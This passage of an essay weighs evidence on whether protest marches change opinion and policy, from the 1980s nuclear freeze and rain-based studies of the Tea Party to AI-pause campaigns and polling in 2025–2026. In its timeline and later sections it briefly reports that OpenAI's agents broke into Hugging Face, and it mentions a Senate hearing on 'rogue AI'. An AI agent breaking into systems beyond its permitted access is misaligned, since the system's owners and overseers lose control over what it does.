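By then, 15 months of amendments had lengthened the resolution from 16 lines to 152 and left it with little meaning. The movement had called for an immediate halt on both sides, but the amended text left the president to decide "when and how" to pursue one. Leon Panetta, a Democratic congressman, told his colleagues that hawks and doves alike could "interpret anything you want" in it. The resolution was non-binding, and the Republican Senate defeated a similar measure. In November NATO began to deploy new American missiles in Europe and Soviet negotiators walked out.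 At the end of 1983, a year and a half after the march, the superpowers were holding no nuclear arms talks.

The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and the campaign's political committee mobilised thousands of volunteers for their candidate, Walter Mondale, but Reagan won 49 states. Before the election, Reagan had adopted part of the movement's message. He repeated the line about nuclear war in his State of the Union address and met the Soviet foreign minister shortly before the vote. His advisers had discussed presenting him as a peacemaker, according to an article by Peterson on the White House's response to the freeze. News coverage of the movement fell sharply after 1983, and by the late 1980s the movement had disappeared from public view.

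The activists had more success with narrower aims. The government had planned 200 MX missiles, each carrying ten warheads. Opponents ranged from ranchers to the Mormon church, and a long lobbying campaign helped persuade Congress to limit the number to 50 in 1985. Some members, including Al Gore, had made their votes for the missile conditional on more serious arms talks, and in late 1983 the administration accepted their proposals for a more flexible negotiating position. The talks remained deadlocked, but this change in position is easier to trace to campaigners than anything that followed the march, because legislators had set conditions and the White House met them.

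A halt to nuclear testing, one part of the proposed freeze, took longer and became law ten years after the Central Park march. A peace group in Oregon helped persuade a state legislator, Mike Kopetski, to run for Congress and brought him to the protests at the Nevada test site. He lost narrowly in 1988, won in 1990 and in 1991 introduced a bill to suspend testing. Its final version imposed a nine-month moratorium and an end to American tests after 1996. President George H. W. Bush opposed it but signed it on 2 October 1992, because its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill with $500 million for a physics project in Texas, his home state.

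### Why the superpowers signed

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians and political scientists disagree about how much protest contributed to it.

Wittner gives the movement most of the credit, relying on what officials said. David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, recalled that many of his colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defence plans. McFarlane told Wittner that officials feared for their weapons budget and for the 1984 election. According to Secretary of State George Shultz's memoir, Reagan said in the autumn of 1983 that if "arms control remains an issue" he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said he had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations into his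 thinking.

Officials seldom admit that protesters worried them, so Gergen and McFarlane are believable when they say so. But a White House can respond to such a worry with better speeches, and neither man says that the worry led to the treaty. Gorbachev's tribute is weaker evidence, since a leader courting Western opinion had good reason to praise Western peace groups.

Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who took part in the movement as a student, makes a smaller claim. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), he concludes that the freeze pushed Reagan into talks earlier than Reagan had intended, but that protest had little influence on the terms once negotiations began. His earlier *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998) compared protest with American decisions across the Cold War and found, in a statistical analysis, that protest was a significant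 source of decisions to seek strategic arms talks. That analysis covers one country and a limited number of decisions, and the same international tension could have produced both the protests and the talks, but his conclusion fits the dates of 1982 well.

The sociologist David Meyer argues that the movement's influence also explains its decline. People stop marching when the government seems to be handling the problem again, so each concession makes the next protest harder to organise. In *How to Save the World*, Meyer puts little trust in memoirs and interviews, because politicians like to claim credit. He prefers to track military doctrine, weapons, spending and treaties, and look for changes that are hard to explain without protest. By these measures the freeze movement won much less than it asked for, since military spending rose and the missiles went to Europe as the movement faded.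 Meyer still argues that the return to arms control gave Gorbachev the leverage to continue his reforms. This is plausible, but it depends on several causal steps, and Gorbachev had many other reasons to reform a failing economy.

The opposite view is that the American build-up forced the Soviet Union to negotiate. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," Bush said in 1992, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis has argued something similar. The main evidence for this view is that Soviet concessions came after the build-up. Wittner replies in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and two other senior Soviet figures denied being overawed by American strength. They would have been reluctant to admit it, so their denials don't settle the matter either.

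Both camps can claim the idea at the centre of the treaty. In November 1981 Reagan offered the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. According to the History News Network, Richard Burt of the State Department told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the idea came from her movement's banners. The administration adopted it to weaken the protesters, and it became the basis of the treaty when Gorbachev accepted it. But the banners belonged to European campaigners, and if they had kept the American missiles out, Reagan would have had less to trade.

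Reagan may also have had aims of his own. He had opposed every earlier nuclear arms agreement, but Knopf sees some evidence that he had a latent dislike of nuclear weapons that the freeze helped to bring out. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of superpower arms control, argues instead that after the public backlash his officials redefined "strategic stability", roughly the condition in which neither side would gain by striking first, to justify the policies they already wanted. If so, the movement changed how the administration justified its policies more than it changed their aims.

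The campaign against nuclear testing helps show how far the movement could push Reagan. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. American activists collected more than a million signatures in support in three months. The proposal was popular, but Reagan kept testing. In 1987 he signed the INF Treaty, which matched an offer he had made in 1981. The biggest change between those years was on the Soviet side. The freeze movement probably made talks start sooner and made it easier for Reagan to agree once Gorbachev took power, but the treaty would have been very unlikely without Gorbachev.

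### How far the precedent fits AI

Forsberg's main idea, turning a demand that one country stop into a demand that both stop, carries over well to Stop the AI Race, which asks each company to pause only if the others do. Her success with voters supports Raemon's guess that Americans would prefer a worldwide ban on superintelligence to a US-only ban. But Reagan's refusal to stop testing is a warning for campaigners who take executives at their word, since a competitor who says he is racing only because of the other side may carry on after that side has stopped.

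In the 1980s two governments owned nearly all nuclear weapons, so their leaders could sign a treaty and carry it out. Frontier AI is built by companies in the United States and China, so a government that signed a treaty would also have to make its companies obey it. The marchers could also argue that a nuclear freeze would free some of the billions taxpayers spent on missiles for schools and housing. AI companies earn revenue from their models, so an AI freeze would impose losses on investors and customers, who would probably fight it.

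Nuclear weapons were also easier to monitor than AI development is. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and underground explosions could be detected by the shaking they caused. The network that now monitors nuclear tests has 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Training an AI model produces no seismic signal, and inspectors would need access to a data centre's computers to learn what the computers were doing. Verifying a halt to the production of nuclear warheads would still have been difficult. Soon after the march, Time's *Flush with success, antinuclear groups still lack direction* criticised the movement for rarely giving negotiation with Moscow more than "glancing, wishful consideration".

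By 1982 the public already knew what nuclear weapons could do. Two cities had been destroyed within living memory, fallout from weapons tests had alarmed parents in the 1950s, and churches and peace groups had campaigned on the subject for decades. The public has no comparable experience of superintelligence, which nobody has seen. Polls cited by AI campaigners show 64 to 69 percent support for a pause or ban, close to the 72 percent support for the nuclear freeze, but many respondents may never have heard the case against a pause or ban.

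In the ballot measures of 1982, after the White House had campaigned against them, the freeze got about 60 percent of the vote, 12 points below its average in the polls. The comparison is loose because the places that voted were not a sample of the whole country. A similar drop would reduce support for an AI ban from the 64 percent found in the Future of Life Institute's poll to 52 percent. Campaigners could learn more by putting an advisory question about a pause on a few local ballots. Activists in western Massachusetts did the same for the freeze in 1980, four months before their movement held its first national conference.

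## What studies of other mass marches have measured

The 1982 nuclear freeze march happened once, in one city, so historians have had to judge its effect from memoirs and the timing of events. Researchers can learn more by comparing many places where protests differed in size.

Even that comparison can mislead. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Protests Can Swing Elections* (2018) describes a study of protests and voting in every congressional election from 1960 to 1990. On average, a wave of liberal protest in a district coincided with a 2 percent gain in the Democratic candidate's share of the vote and a 6 percent loss in the Republican's. But a district turning against the Republicans will probably hold more liberal protests and also elect more Democrats, even if the protests change nobody's vote. The most convincing studies are therefore natural experiments, most of which use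 differences in the weather.

### The Tea Party in the rain

The Tea Party was a conservative movement against taxes and government spending that began in early 2009, after the financial crisis. It held its first large nationwide rallies on 15 April 2009, the deadline for American income tax returns. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) asked whether the rallies changed what voters and politicians did. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part in 542 counties, with an average of 815 people in each.

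The tax calendar fixed the date, so organisers could not wait for good weather. The researchers counted a county as wet if it got at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day, and 588 of the 2,758 counties they studied were wet.

Because rainy regions may differ politically from dry ones, the researchers used weather records going back to 1980 to compare counties with a similar chance of rain, and adjusted for region, population, income, race and earlier election results. They also checked whether rain on the day of the rallies was linked to how counties had voted in 2008, which it could not have affected, and found no link.

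Rain roughly halved attendance, and the counties without rain continued to differ from the rainy ones for at least a year and a half. The figures in this table are percentages of a county's population.

| | Extra in dry counties | Average for all counties |
|---|---|---|
| People at the 2009 rallies | 0.082 | 0.16 |
| Local Tea Party organisers in 2010 | 0.008 | 0.058 |
| People at the 2010 rallies | 0.065 | 0.070 |
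| Republican votes for the House in 2010 | 1.04 | 15.0 |

People in dry counties also gave about 15 percent more to a leading Tea Party fundraising committee. In an October 2010 survey of about 1,100 people, strong support for the movement averaged 12 percent and was 5.7 percentage points higher in dry districts than in wet ones. People in dry districts were also more likely to oppose higher taxes on incomes above $250,000, which suggests that some of them had adopted the protesters' views.

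Members of Congress from dry districts also voted slightly more conservatively. The American Conservative Union, a lobby group, gives each member of the House a yearly score from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative). In 2010 members from dry districts scored 3 to 4 points higher than members from wet ones, or about one more conservative vote out of 24. That difference is small compared with the 85 points between the average Democrat and the average Republican. Democrats from dry districts were also 9 percentage points more likely to retire before the 2010 election, but only about 12 of the 256 Democrats retired, so a few personal decisions could have produced much of that difference.

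### From a wet day to an effect per protester

As in the earlier invented example of 100 towns, the researchers divide the extra effect in dry places by the extra protesters. In the dry counties, an extra 0.082 percent of the population went to a rally in 2009, and an extra 1.04 percent voted Republican in 2010. If rain affected the election only by keeping people away from the rallies, the extra protesters must account for all the extra votes:

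1.04 ÷ 0.082 = 12.7 votes per protester.

Madestam and colleagues get 12.6 votes per person at a rally from their unrounded figures. Each person could cast only one vote, so most of the effect must have come through other people. The number of Democratic votes hardly changed, which suggests that the rallies mainly brought out people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

The margin of error runs from about 4 votes per protester to 21, so the true figure could easily be much lower. The estimate also depends on the crowd counts, which the researchers averaged from three sources that often disagreed. If they had used the highest count for each county, rain would have kept away 0.170 percent of the population instead of 0.082, and the effect would have been about 6 votes per protester. They estimate that the rallies brought the Republicans 3.2 to 5.8 million votes nationwide, or about 7 votes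 per protester.

The calculation fails if rain changed anything that mattered besides attendance. People who did turn up in the rain probably had a worse time and talked to fewer strangers. Around the day of the rallies, newspapers in wet areas also ran about one fewer article a week on the Tea Party, a drop of 20 to 25 percent, and editors may have been responding to the weather as well as to the smaller crowds. If so, the calculation overstates the effect of each missing protester, because it includes the rain's effects on everyone else. The researchers admit this, but their simpler finding, that a dry rally helped the movement more than a wet one, would still hold.

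Critics object more broadly that rain influences so many things that a researcher cannot easily claim it affected an outcome through protest alone. Concha Arriagada and Naddeo (2021), who study how sunshine affects voters, cite a catalogue of 279 studies that use rainfall to study economic questions. The problem is serious for studies of rainfall over a season, but less so here, because one wet day in April would have had few other ways to affect an election 18 months later.

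Coincidence is harder to rule out, because rain falls on whole regions at once and 588 wet counties therefore do not provide 588 separate tests. If one storm covered an area where support for the Republicans was already falling, the results would look much the same. To find out how often this might happen, the researchers repeated the analysis with the rain from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, when there were no Tea Party rallies. Only 1 percent of those days gave a larger difference in attendance at the 2009 rallies than the actual rally day did, but 9 percent gave a larger difference in the Republican vote. The evidence that rain kept people at home is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their absence reduced the Republican vote.

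The estimate also applies only to people who would stay home if it rained. They are probably less committed than the average protester, and they may have had more undecided friends to persuade. The estimate may therefore not hold for people who would fly across the country to march on Washington.

### Why the rallies may have worked

The Belgian experiment described earlier found that politicians respond to the size of a crowd. The Tea Party rallies seem to have done more than show politicians what voters thought, because the gap between members from dry and wet districts was slightly larger in 2010 than in 2009. If the rallies had only conveyed voters' opinions, the weather should have made little lasting difference. Representatives could have allowed for the rain, and polls and letters would soon have corrected any mistake.

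Madestam and colleagues conclude that the rallies changed the voters themselves. People met there, formed local groups and then persuaded their neighbours. In interviews, Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson also found that the founders of local Tea Party groups had often first met at a rally. The data cannot show how much of the effect came from these friendships and how much from stronger organisations or a habit of protesting.

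Either way, the effects were local, which is a problem for MIRI's plan. If 100,000 people came to Washington in equal numbers from all 435 congressional districts, about 230 would come from each. They would spend the day among strangers from other states and then go home. Organisers could keep some of the local benefit by having people from the same district travel together.

The rallies also give campaigners little reason to expect each march to be bigger than the last. Average attendance in 2010 was less than half that of 2009, though the movement had become far more influential. One activist in Virginia said that after a big rally in Washington in September 2009, further rallies seemed "anticlimactic".

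Unlike AI campaigners, the Tea Party had support from national groups such as Americans for Prosperity and FreedomWorks, and voters who liked its message had a party to vote for. Its protests succeeded mostly by electing Republicans. PauseAI US worries about AI becoming a partisan issue, so it is trying to do without the party alignment that gave the Tea Party most of its power.

### Civil rights protest and the news

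Few black Americans held office in the 1960s, and they faced an often hostile white majority. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) examines how people in that position could get their demands taken up. It covers black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 and the news coverage, congressional speeches, opinion polls and election results that followed.

Peaceful protests got civil rights into the news, most effectively when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Journalists then tended to report the protesters' demands. When protesters started the violence, the coverage was more often about crime and disorder. Wasow calls this process "agenda seeding" because activists plant a subject in the news that politicians and voters then take up.

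According to a summary by PoliSciData, a website for students of politics, the Democratic share of the presidential vote was 1.6 to 2.5 percent higher in counties near nonviolent protests. In 1968, violent protests probably moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, a shift that may have decided the election.

Wasow used different methods for the two estimates. For the violence of 1968, he used rain in much the same way as the Tea Party study did. For the peaceful protests, he compared counties near the protests with counties further away. But activists did not choose where to march at random, and if they preferred places where they expected support, those places might have become more Democratic anyway. The range for 1968 is also so wide that the violence could have had a small effect or a large one.

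It is uncertain how much of this applies today. Ryan Enos, a political scientist quoted by Daniela Blei, warns that racial attitudes have changed since the 1960s and that the riots of that decade were far more destructive than recent ones. AI protesters also rarely face the confrontation that made peaceful civil rights marches newsworthy, because the police escort them and the companies mostly ignore them.

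### Marches against Trump and Le Pen

The Women's March took place on 21 January 2017, the day after Donald Trump's first inauguration. In *Did the Women's March Work?*, Pinckney (2019) writes that the march and its more than 600 "sister marches" probably made up the largest single day of protest in American history. About three million people took part.

Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, tested whether the march affected the congressional elections of November 2018. They too relied on the weather, but had a computer choose the weather measures that best predicted attendance rather than settling on rain in advance. Searching many measures helps to predict attendance, but also makes a chance pattern easier to mistake for a real one. They found that more protesters led to higher voter turnout and more support for female and ethnic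 minority candidates.

In *The Impact of the 2017 Women's March on Female Political Representation*, Alessandra Moresi compared places nearer to and further from the protests. Near the protests, more conservative women ran in Republican primaries, but they did not go on to win. Democratic women ran and won in greater numbers, but the increase was just as large in places far from any protest.

These two results are compatible, because one concerns votes and the other candidacies. A widely televised march could also inspire a woman hundreds of miles away to run for office, but neither method would detect this, because both can only find effects that are stronger in some places than in others. The Democratic women may also have been reacting to Trump's victory rather than to the march.

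In France, crowds marched in 2002 against Jean-Marie Le Pen, the far-right candidate who had reached the final round of the presidential election. *Is Demonstrating against the Far Right Worth It?* (Lagios, Méon and Tojerow, 2022) compared towns where rain reduced the crowds with towns where it did not. Larger protests reduced both votes for Le Pen and abstentions, and helped his opponent, Jacques Chirac. The protests seem to have made it less respectable to vote for Le Pen, and local newspapers and broadcasters spread the effect to nearby towns.

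The French marchers had an unusually easy task because they were asking people to vote, within days, against a candidate whom most voters already rejected. AI campaigners who want a treaty cannot ask passers-by to vote for one.

### Fourteen movements since 2017

Most of these researchers chose a movement that was already famous, but Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, began with a list of nearly every American protest from January 2017 to May 2022, about 110,000 events. They looked for months when protest on a subject jumped, and found 14 waves for which they had survey data. The subjects included climate change, gun control, immigration, women's rights and racism. The largest wave, the first Women's March, drew more than four million people within two weeks, and the smallest drew fewer than 30,000.

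They then tracked what people posted on Twitter, searched for on Google and told pollsters. One of their surveys included interviews with nearly 500,000 people over 18 months, with new respondents every day, so they could look for a change in opinion within weeks of a protest.

They made three comparisons, each of which addresses a weakness in the others. They first compared the whole country before and after each wave began. This includes effects that spread through national news, but it cannot separate the effects of a protest from those of the event that provoked it. They therefore repeated the comparison using only marches that organisers had planned well in advance, such as the Climate Strike and the later Women's Marches. Finally, they compared counties that had protests with counties without them. This removes anything that affected the whole country equally, including any effect the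 protests had through national television.

Tweets and searches about a protest wave's subject reliably jumped on the day the wave began, but returned to normal within about two weeks. For three or four months, more people also named the subject in Gallup's monthly poll as one of the country's most important problems. For marches planned in advance, this increase was about a third as large and disappeared after a month. Counties with protests showed no clear increase compared with counties without them. For most waves, then, the news that set off the protests may have raised the subject's salience more than the protests did.

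Policy views and voting intentions hardly changed. The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests in 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. Americans' views on race became more liberal and stayed that way for some time. Fewer people said they would vote for Trump, although that result depended on how the researchers analyzed the data.

It isn't clear how much of the change in 2020 came from the protests. Gethin and Pons cite a study that found racial attitudes shifted no more in areas with many protests than in areas with few, as one would expect if people were reacting to the video of Floyd's death. Another found that counties with more protest moved further towards the Democrats between 2016 and 2020.

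Gethin and Pons suggest that exceptional media coverage may explain why the protests of 2020 were an exception. Size does not explain it, because the Women's Marches of 2017 and 2018 and the 2018 March for Our Lives against gun violence all drew more people, and none of them had a consistent effect on attitudes.

*The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, a revised version of the paper, adds official election results and data on what politicians proposed and passed. It again finds minimal effects except in 2020, when the protests increased support for the Democrats and led to more legislative activity on race. It now suggests that protests which break the usual rules achieve more than orderly ones, and states that protests generally cause a backlash only if they turn violent. A single exception is weak support for these conclusions. The 2020 protests also differed from the others because they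 followed a filmed killing and took place during a pandemic, when many people were at home watching the news.

The study has other limits. More than half of the protests on the list have no crowd count, so the researchers mostly recorded whether a county had any protest, however small. All 14 protest waves were liberal. The researchers also did not measure whether people joined groups or became organisers, so they could have missed the main effect that the Tea Party study found.

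### The 3.5 percent rule

Campaigners often say that no government can withstand a movement once 3.5 percent of the population takes part. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who collected data with Maria Stephan on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The campaigns tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or create a new state. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign had failed if 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak.

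Chenoweth has since named two exceptions to the 3.5 percent rule. A revolt in Brunei in 1962 failed although about 4 percent of the population took part, and the uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011 failed with about 6 percent. Chenoweth has also cautioned that the rule describes the past and does not guarantee success, and that most of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded never reached 3.5 percent. Gethin and Pons cite Chenoweth's finding that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen to its lowest in more than a century.

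The United States has about 342 million people, so the rule would require

342 million × 0.035 = 12 million people.

The march that MIRI hopes for would bring out

100,000 ÷ 342 million = 0.03 percent of the population.

Campaigners would need 120 marches of that size on the same day. Even the Women's March of 2017 reached only about 1 percent.

But there is little reason to think AI campaigners need 12 million people, or that 12 million would be enough. A dictator falls when soldiers refuse to shoot and officials stop obeying orders, which becomes more likely as more of their friends and relatives join the crowd. A law on AI needs a majority in a legislature, not defections from the army or the civil service, and legislators often pass laws nobody has marched for. In Peculiar, Missouri, a crowd equal to 1 percent of the city's population came to the meeting at which the aldermen first halted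 data centres.

A huge crowd can also fail to get a law passed. Members of Congress can lose a vote on AI and keep their jobs, and they can offer a hearing or a weak bill until the marchers lose interest, as they did with the freeze resolution of 1983. Even for dictatorships, the rule may have cause and effect partly backwards, because people are more willing to join a revolt once the government looks likely to fall.

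### Attention, opinion and organisation

The studies support some explanations of how protest works better than others. There is good evidence that protest can draw attention to a subject. Wasow found this effect in 1960s newspapers, and Gethin and Pons found it on Twitter and Google, where it faded within two weeks. A march may therefore help most when a decision is only days away, as in France in 2002, or when campaigners have something ready for newly interested people to do.

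The evidence on whether marches change public opinion is mixed. Some Americans seem to have adopted the Tea Party's views, and French protesters apparently made Le Pen's views less acceptable, but most of the recent American protest waves changed opinion very little. In the Tea Party study, the change lasted because local groups kept working after the rallies. That explanation is promising but not well tested, because only one of these studies measured organisation in any detail.

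The Tea Party may really have had more effect than the recent waves, since it was new, while most Americans already had firm views on guns, abortion or Trump by 2017. AI is closer to the Tea Party, because many people have not yet made up their minds about it. But the difference may also come from which studies get written and published. An economist who finds that rain during a march had no effect on an election has a less interesting paper and may never finish it, and journals may be less keen to print it. Published studies would then make protest look more powerful than it is. Gethin and Pons avoided part of this problem by including every wave that met their definition, and they found the weakest effects.

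In a discussion of *Protest Movements* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of Social Change Lab's review of the evidence pointed out that a collection of positive results could be badly misleading. Under the usual standard of statistical significance, 5 percent of studies of a useless method will appear to find an effect, so a reviewer could collect 50 positive results from 1,000 such studies and call them strong evidence. The critic also thought that people surveyed about protests may give the answers they think the researchers want.

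Reviewers often have a stake in the answer as well. The Climate Emergency Fund pays for climate protest, and its *Literature Review* (2026) reports that for 39 percent of the pipeline projects they opposed, movements stopped or suspended the project or drove away key investors. As with the counts of blocked data centres, that figure means little without a comparison with pipelines that nobody opposed.

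Michael Dickens tried to correct for weak studies in *Do Protests Work?* (2025) by considering only the most rigorous research. He was 90 percent confident that protests work in certain contexts, but could not tell how far the results apply elsewhere. That seems right, though Gethin and Pons's findings suggest those contexts may be uncommon.

All of these movements were much larger than the campaigns against AI, and none of the studies measured the effect of a few hundred people marching alone. Even the smallest wave in Gethin and Pons's study was many times the size of the October walkout, which probably involved about 1,200 people. Many individual Tea Party rallies were no bigger than the marches in London, but they were part of a day of protest that drew at least 440,000 people and appeared on every news channel.

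Researchers would struggle to measure even a fairly large effect from a march against AI development. If each of the 300 people who marched in London in February 2026 had as much influence as a Tea Party protester, they would change 300 × 12.6 = 3,780 votes. That is 0.04 percent of the city's roughly nine million people, and ordinary swings between elections are far larger.

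## What moved opinion and policy on AI in 2025 and 2026

AI became a much bigger political issue in 2026. Two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, the chief executive of Anthropic called for a slower pace, and voters rated AI as more important than they had a year earlier. Protesters had asked for something similar before all of this, but larger events happened in between, and most Americans already wanted slower development before there were large marches for it.

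### Support for slowing AI

In August 2023, 72 percent of American voters told YouGov they preferred slowing down AI development, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a list of polls that favour regulation. PauseAI held its first international day of protest two months later. In 2025, 77 percent of people in an Axios Harris poll said companies should get AI right even if progress was slower (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025). That December, 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach, according to Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025).

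The pollsters asked different questions, so the apparent slow rise in these figures may not reflect a change in opinion. Fox News, for example, made voters choose between managing the risks of AI and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

Two polls from 2026 are closer in wording. In May, 71 percent of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In late September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, 64 percent said so in the AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the share fell, but it does make a large rise over the summer unlikely.

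Surveys that repeat the same question give better evidence of change. In Britain, the share of people who told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in its next survey. Transformer reported that rise in late 2025, when PauseAI UK's largest protest to date had drawn a few dozen people. In the United States, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that a growing number of people saw more harm than good from AI in daily life and education.

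Researchers can learn still more by going back to the same people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) covers 1,320 American adults interviewed in June and July, 1,241 of whom had also answered in February and March. The San Francisco march of 21 March fell just after the earlier interviews. But the city has only about 0.24 percent of the country's population, so a representative sample would include about

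1,320 × 0.0024 = 3 people

from San Francisco. Three people cannot show whether a local march changed anyone's mind. The summer interviews also ended on 19 July, seven weeks before Coxon resigned. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes another survey, with three waves since October 2024, but its researchers finished the latest wave on 1 August.

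People who want slower AI development do not necessarily want a ban. In a CBS and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, days after Coxon's resignation, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). These results seem to conflict with the Future of Life Institute's finding that 64 percent favoured prohibiting superintelligence until it was safe. Some people may hold both views, wanting better medical AI but opposing superintelligence. Others may agree with whichever concern the pollster mentions.

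### How much AI matters to voters

AI's importance to voters changed more clearly than support did. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026), David Shor's polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance, but it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. By September it was 22nd and had gained as much in one week as in the whole previous year, according to a post by Shor that the blogger Zvi reproduced.

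The rise during 2025 came before any march against AI had drawn more than about 100 people. The September jump came while Coxon's warning was spreading online. San Francisco's march on 17 September drew only dozens of people, too few to explain a national change of that size.

Shor's firm works for Democrats, and *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, called the firm's earlier AI report a party messaging document. The report's last slide identified the AI rhetoric that best "increases support for Democrats", which is a good reason to be careful with the firm's tests of slogans. A ranking of 39 issues is less exposed to this bias because it compares AI with 38 other subjects. But a rank can exaggerate a change. If many issues in the middle of the list have similar scores, a small increase can move one up several places.

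Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published a month after Coxon's post, also found that AI ranked well below the main issues. Among registered voters, 44 percent called AI very important to their vote, placing it 11th of 16 issues, compared with 84 percent for the economy. Pew's figure is a single reading, so it cannot confirm the September jump.

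AI was very important to 54 percent of voters who backed Democratic candidates and 34 percent of those who backed Republicans. But in a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities in both parties said the government has done too little to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans.

### The events in order

The table sets the main protests beside other events that could have changed opinion or policy.

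| Date | Protests | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | – | 72 percent of voters prefer slowing AI |
| 21 October 2023 | First international day of protest | – |
| 30 June 2025 | A few dozen people at Google DeepMind | – |
| September 2025 | Three hunger strikers | Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| January 2026 | – | AI ranks 29th of 39 issues |
| 28 February | About 300 march in London | – |
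| 21 March | Up to 200 march in San Francisco | – |
| July | 200 to 400 march in San Francisco (11 July) | OpenAI acknowledges that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | – | AI company employees ask Washington for tools to slow AI |
| 3 September | – | Sanders and Casar introduce their bill |
| 8 September | – | Coxon's resignation post |
| 12 September | – | Amodei's essay |
| 17 September | Dozens march in San Francisco | – |
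| 29 September | – | White House accord |
| 20 October | Walkout, probably about 1,200 people | – |
| 3 November | – | Congressional elections |
| 14–21 November | Rallies in San Francisco and a march in London | – |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed. It would also create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology, according to Common Dreams. They introduced the bill five days before Coxon's post, so his resignation cannot have caused it. The July break-in, the employees' letter or the marches could have.

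Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four days after Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei's reasoning was close to that behind the marchers' conditional pause, since he wanted companies to slow down together, but he did not make the promise the marchers had asked for.

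The accord of 29 September is voluntary and calls only for internal and external reviews at the AI companies that signed it, according to Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. Trump had dismissed calls for more regulation because he wanted to keep the country's lead over China. The accord may have been a response to public pressure, but it did not slow AI development.

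In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *Why it matters that 2026 wasn't all turnout* (Morris, 2026) credits high turnout among their voters and a broad shift of opinion against Trump on several issues. AI is unlikely to have decided the result. Pointer reported that in the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of people trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither.

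The election could still have a large effect on AI policy. Sanders has called on "the new Democratic majority" to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. If Congress passed his bill in 2027, campaigners could truthfully say that a national walkout had come first, but the change of majority, which had little to do with AI, would probably have contributed more.

### The reasons legislators and officials gave

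Public statements offer a more direct test, because a legislator moved by a march might mention it. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause and a ban the day after hundreds of people marched against AI in London in November. But she was responding to Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had just written that people could lose control of AI. Common Dreams quotes her asking how many more "engineers and scientists" would have to warn Congress. Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton. Only Leo McKee-Reid, the co-founder of an AI safety start-up, responded to the march itself, and he supported a temporary pause.

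Zvi traces Casar's concern to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which Casar read before the break-in made the subject urgent. That is the best-documented link between any campaign and the bill. MIRI's march pledge page shares the book's title and website, but Casar's reading of the book doesn't show that the pledge influenced him.

Soares told the magazine Intelligencer that he used to struggle for legislators' attention. After Coxon resigned, he had a meeting in Washington with one representative, and about six members of the House came through the room, asking basic questions such as "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?" The break-in and the resignation can explain this sudden interest. The argument alone can't, because Soares had been making much the same one for years and his book had been on sale for a year. Marches in the preceding months had not drawn the same interest from legislators.

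Congress also heard mostly from specialists. Witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI" included Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, displayed a slide about Hugging Face. One observer, whose account Zvi reproduces, heard a senator ask whether Congress should simply make recursive self-improvement illegal. The protesters outside Anthropic in November wanted the same ban, but the senator had asked about it before their protest.

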